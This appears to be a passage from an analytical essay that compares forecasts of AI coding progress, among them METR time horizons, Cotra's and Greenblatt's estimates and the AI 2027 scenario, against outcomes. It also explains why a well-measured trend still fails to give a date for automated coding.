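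We can't rank the measures from one case, particularly when we choose its date in hindsight. Any measure that rises steadily will seem to have given early warning of whatever happens next. The choice of date also affects how the measures compare. If we chose mid-May 2025 instead, the growth in adoption would coincide with the threshold, and METR's first trial would have found a slowdown as agents were crossing it. Adoption is also part of the evidence for the date, so we can't use it as an independent test. A fair comparison would need many thresholds in different kinds of work, including cases where scores rose for years and nobody found the models useful.

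### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts written down in advance are a fairer test because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. Some predict how far a trend will go, and others when a milestone will arrive.

In late 2025, 10 to 12 METR staff answered an informal poll on how long the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Their median was probably a little over 20 hours. The longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes, so reaching 20 hours would take nearly three doublings in about a year, while the old trend of one doubling every seven months implied fewer than two.

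Even that was probably too cautious. If recent models can do tasks that take people a working week, as Faisal reports, the horizon has passed 32 hours. But METR now uses different tasks. The staff had foreseen this problem and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a comparable measure by the end of the year.

Cotra made a similar forecast on 14 January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then raised the estimate to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The outcome so far, a working week of about 40 hours, is near the top of the January range and well below the revised estimate. The revision may have put too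 much weight on one noisy result, although the change of tasks makes this comparison rough too.

Another forecaster tried to predict the METR time horizons of two new models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from their scores on other benchmarks. The forecaster combined ten benchmarks into one ability score, then used eight earlier models to fit METR's horizons to that score. This method gave Opus a very high horizon because of one unusually good puzzle score, and the forecaster only partly trusted it.

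| | Forecaster's guess | Average guess of social media followers | METR's first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 hours | 7.9 hours | 14.5 hours, later corrected to about 12 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 hours | 8.7 hours | 6.5 hours |

Predicting one model's time horizon is much harder than predicting the trend. In results from Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, the forecaster was 27% too low for one model and 27% too high for the other, using the corrected figure for Opus. The followers also expected the wrong model to come first. But METR's confidence interval for Opus ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result doesn't rule out the guesses of around eight hours.

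*METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that time horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's new data gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but the forecast also covers 2027.

O'Laughlin and colleagues predicted that Claude Code would write at least 20% of daily public commits by the end of 2026. If its share had kept doubling every month, it would have reached 20% by late April, so they were already assuming a slowdown. In November, 21% of public pull requests showed a sign of any agent, which suggests that Claude Code alone was still somewhat below 20%. But commits and pull requests are different units, so the forecast may still prove right.

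### Forecasts of a milestone

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that by early 2027 match the best human programmers while working much faster and at lower cost. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland says this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But Lifland's median for this "superhuman coder" was 2030, and the group's model gave December 2028.

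The deadline hasn't arrived, but parts of the scenario can already be checked. Its early 2026 chapter was called "Coding Automation", which was a very good guess eight months before December. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario describes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, estimates that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The group is assessing its own forecast, and the result depends on which predictions it includes.

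The group now forecasts a slightly easier milestone, the *automated coder*, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would happen in mid-2027. By the same arithmetic, the range of 70–90% gives dates from about February to September 2027. These dates all assume that the scenario describes the remaining steps correctly.

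The group's model gave later dates. Between the end of 2025 and its update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved about a year and a half earlier after only a few months of new evidence. These revisions show how unstable such forecasts are, though they don't show that either the old or the new dates are wrong.

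A forecast by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is easier to judge, although it concerned AI progress as a whole. In *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI*, written in the second half of 2025, Greenblatt considered agents that could complete about half of the eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company. Greenblatt estimated that these agents might make engineers twice as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast, because engineering is just one of its inputs.

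A second method gave similar results. Greenblatt assumed that AI was already making progress 1.05 times as fast and would make it 3.6 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder, five years away at the current pace. The speed-up after Y years of progress at that pace is then

1 + 0.05 × (2.6 / 0.05)^(Y/5)

This gives 1.14 after 1.3 years and 1.24 after two. Faster progress also brings the later stages sooner, so the full calculation gives 1.15 and 1.30.

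About a year later, METR's estimates for Anthropic (twice the earlier pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI) imply a speed-up of about 1.8x. Applying the same share to METR's lower estimate, which includes all developers, gives about 1.3x. Greenblatt's figure for that time was therefore probably too low, though it would be consistent with METR's lowest estimate.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt had already found one reason for underestimating progress. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon to be about four times as long on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. It was about 20 times as long, because an agent can write tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. On tasks chosen at random inside AI companies, horizons were two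 to three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%.

Two other milestone forecasts are too recent to judge. Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* (May 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, most likely starting with a less advanced model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly, people can focus on the rest and work 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Kwa assumed AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, making researchers 1.33 to 2 times as fast.

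In July, Kwa calculated that the amount of code Anthropic was adding implied more than a twofold speed-up from coding agents alone. The agents had improved since January, so this doesn't contradict the January range. Some METR colleagues disagreed with the calculation. Kwa also can't test the model on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### Why a good trend doesn't give a date

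Suppose someone in spring 2025 wanted to predict when coding agents would become useful. OpenAI had just released o3, with a 50% time horizon of about two hours. The forecaster would need to know how fast the horizon was growing and how long it had to be before agents were useful. The next table gives the predicted date for each combination of growth rate and required horizon.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
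|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Already passed | Already passed |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | February 2026 | October 2025 |
| 16 hours | January 2027 | April 2026 |
| 40 hours | October 2027 | September 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A forecaster who knew that this was the right level would have predicted a date within about two months of December using either trend. But nobody knew the right level, and one hour would have been a sensible guess, since plenty of programming tasks take that long. So would two working days, or 16 hours. On the seven-month trend, choosing 16 hours instead of 5 hours 20 minutes makes the predicted date 11 months later, while choosing the wrong trend with the right level moves it by only four months.

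More time-horizon data would have improved the estimate of the trend, but not of the level at which agents become useful, which also depends on checking, price and other things the horizon doesn't measure. People discover that level by using the agents, so at least some agents have already passed it by then.

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem with the automated coder. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his estimate of four months per doubling. So perhaps a third of the year-and-a-half change in the median came from lowering the requirement rather than from faster growth. The share may be smaller, because later doublings can be faster in the model.

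There may be no fixed number of hours to find. Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually breaks down into parts that different people can do. If agents could reliably do two-week tasks and divide the work well, they might manage projects of almost any length, and the horizon would rise sharply without much further gain in ability. Kwa found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model, which sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

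The group has therefore started to give more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now u, has to reach U, and uplift minus one doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. This gives about 21 months from mid-2026, or spring 2028. The required level matters much less here, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months. The current level matters more:

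| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's trial | 44 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research work | 24 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff in April | 13 |

The change replaces an unknown future level, the time horizon an automated coder will need, with the present uplift from AI, which researchers can measure in principle but have had trouble measuring. This is an improvement because a trial or a careful study of working time could narrow the range within months, whereas nobody can observe the required horizon today. But the formula would not have worked for coding agents in early 2025, because it gives no answer until AI makes people faster, and METR was then measuring an uplift below one.
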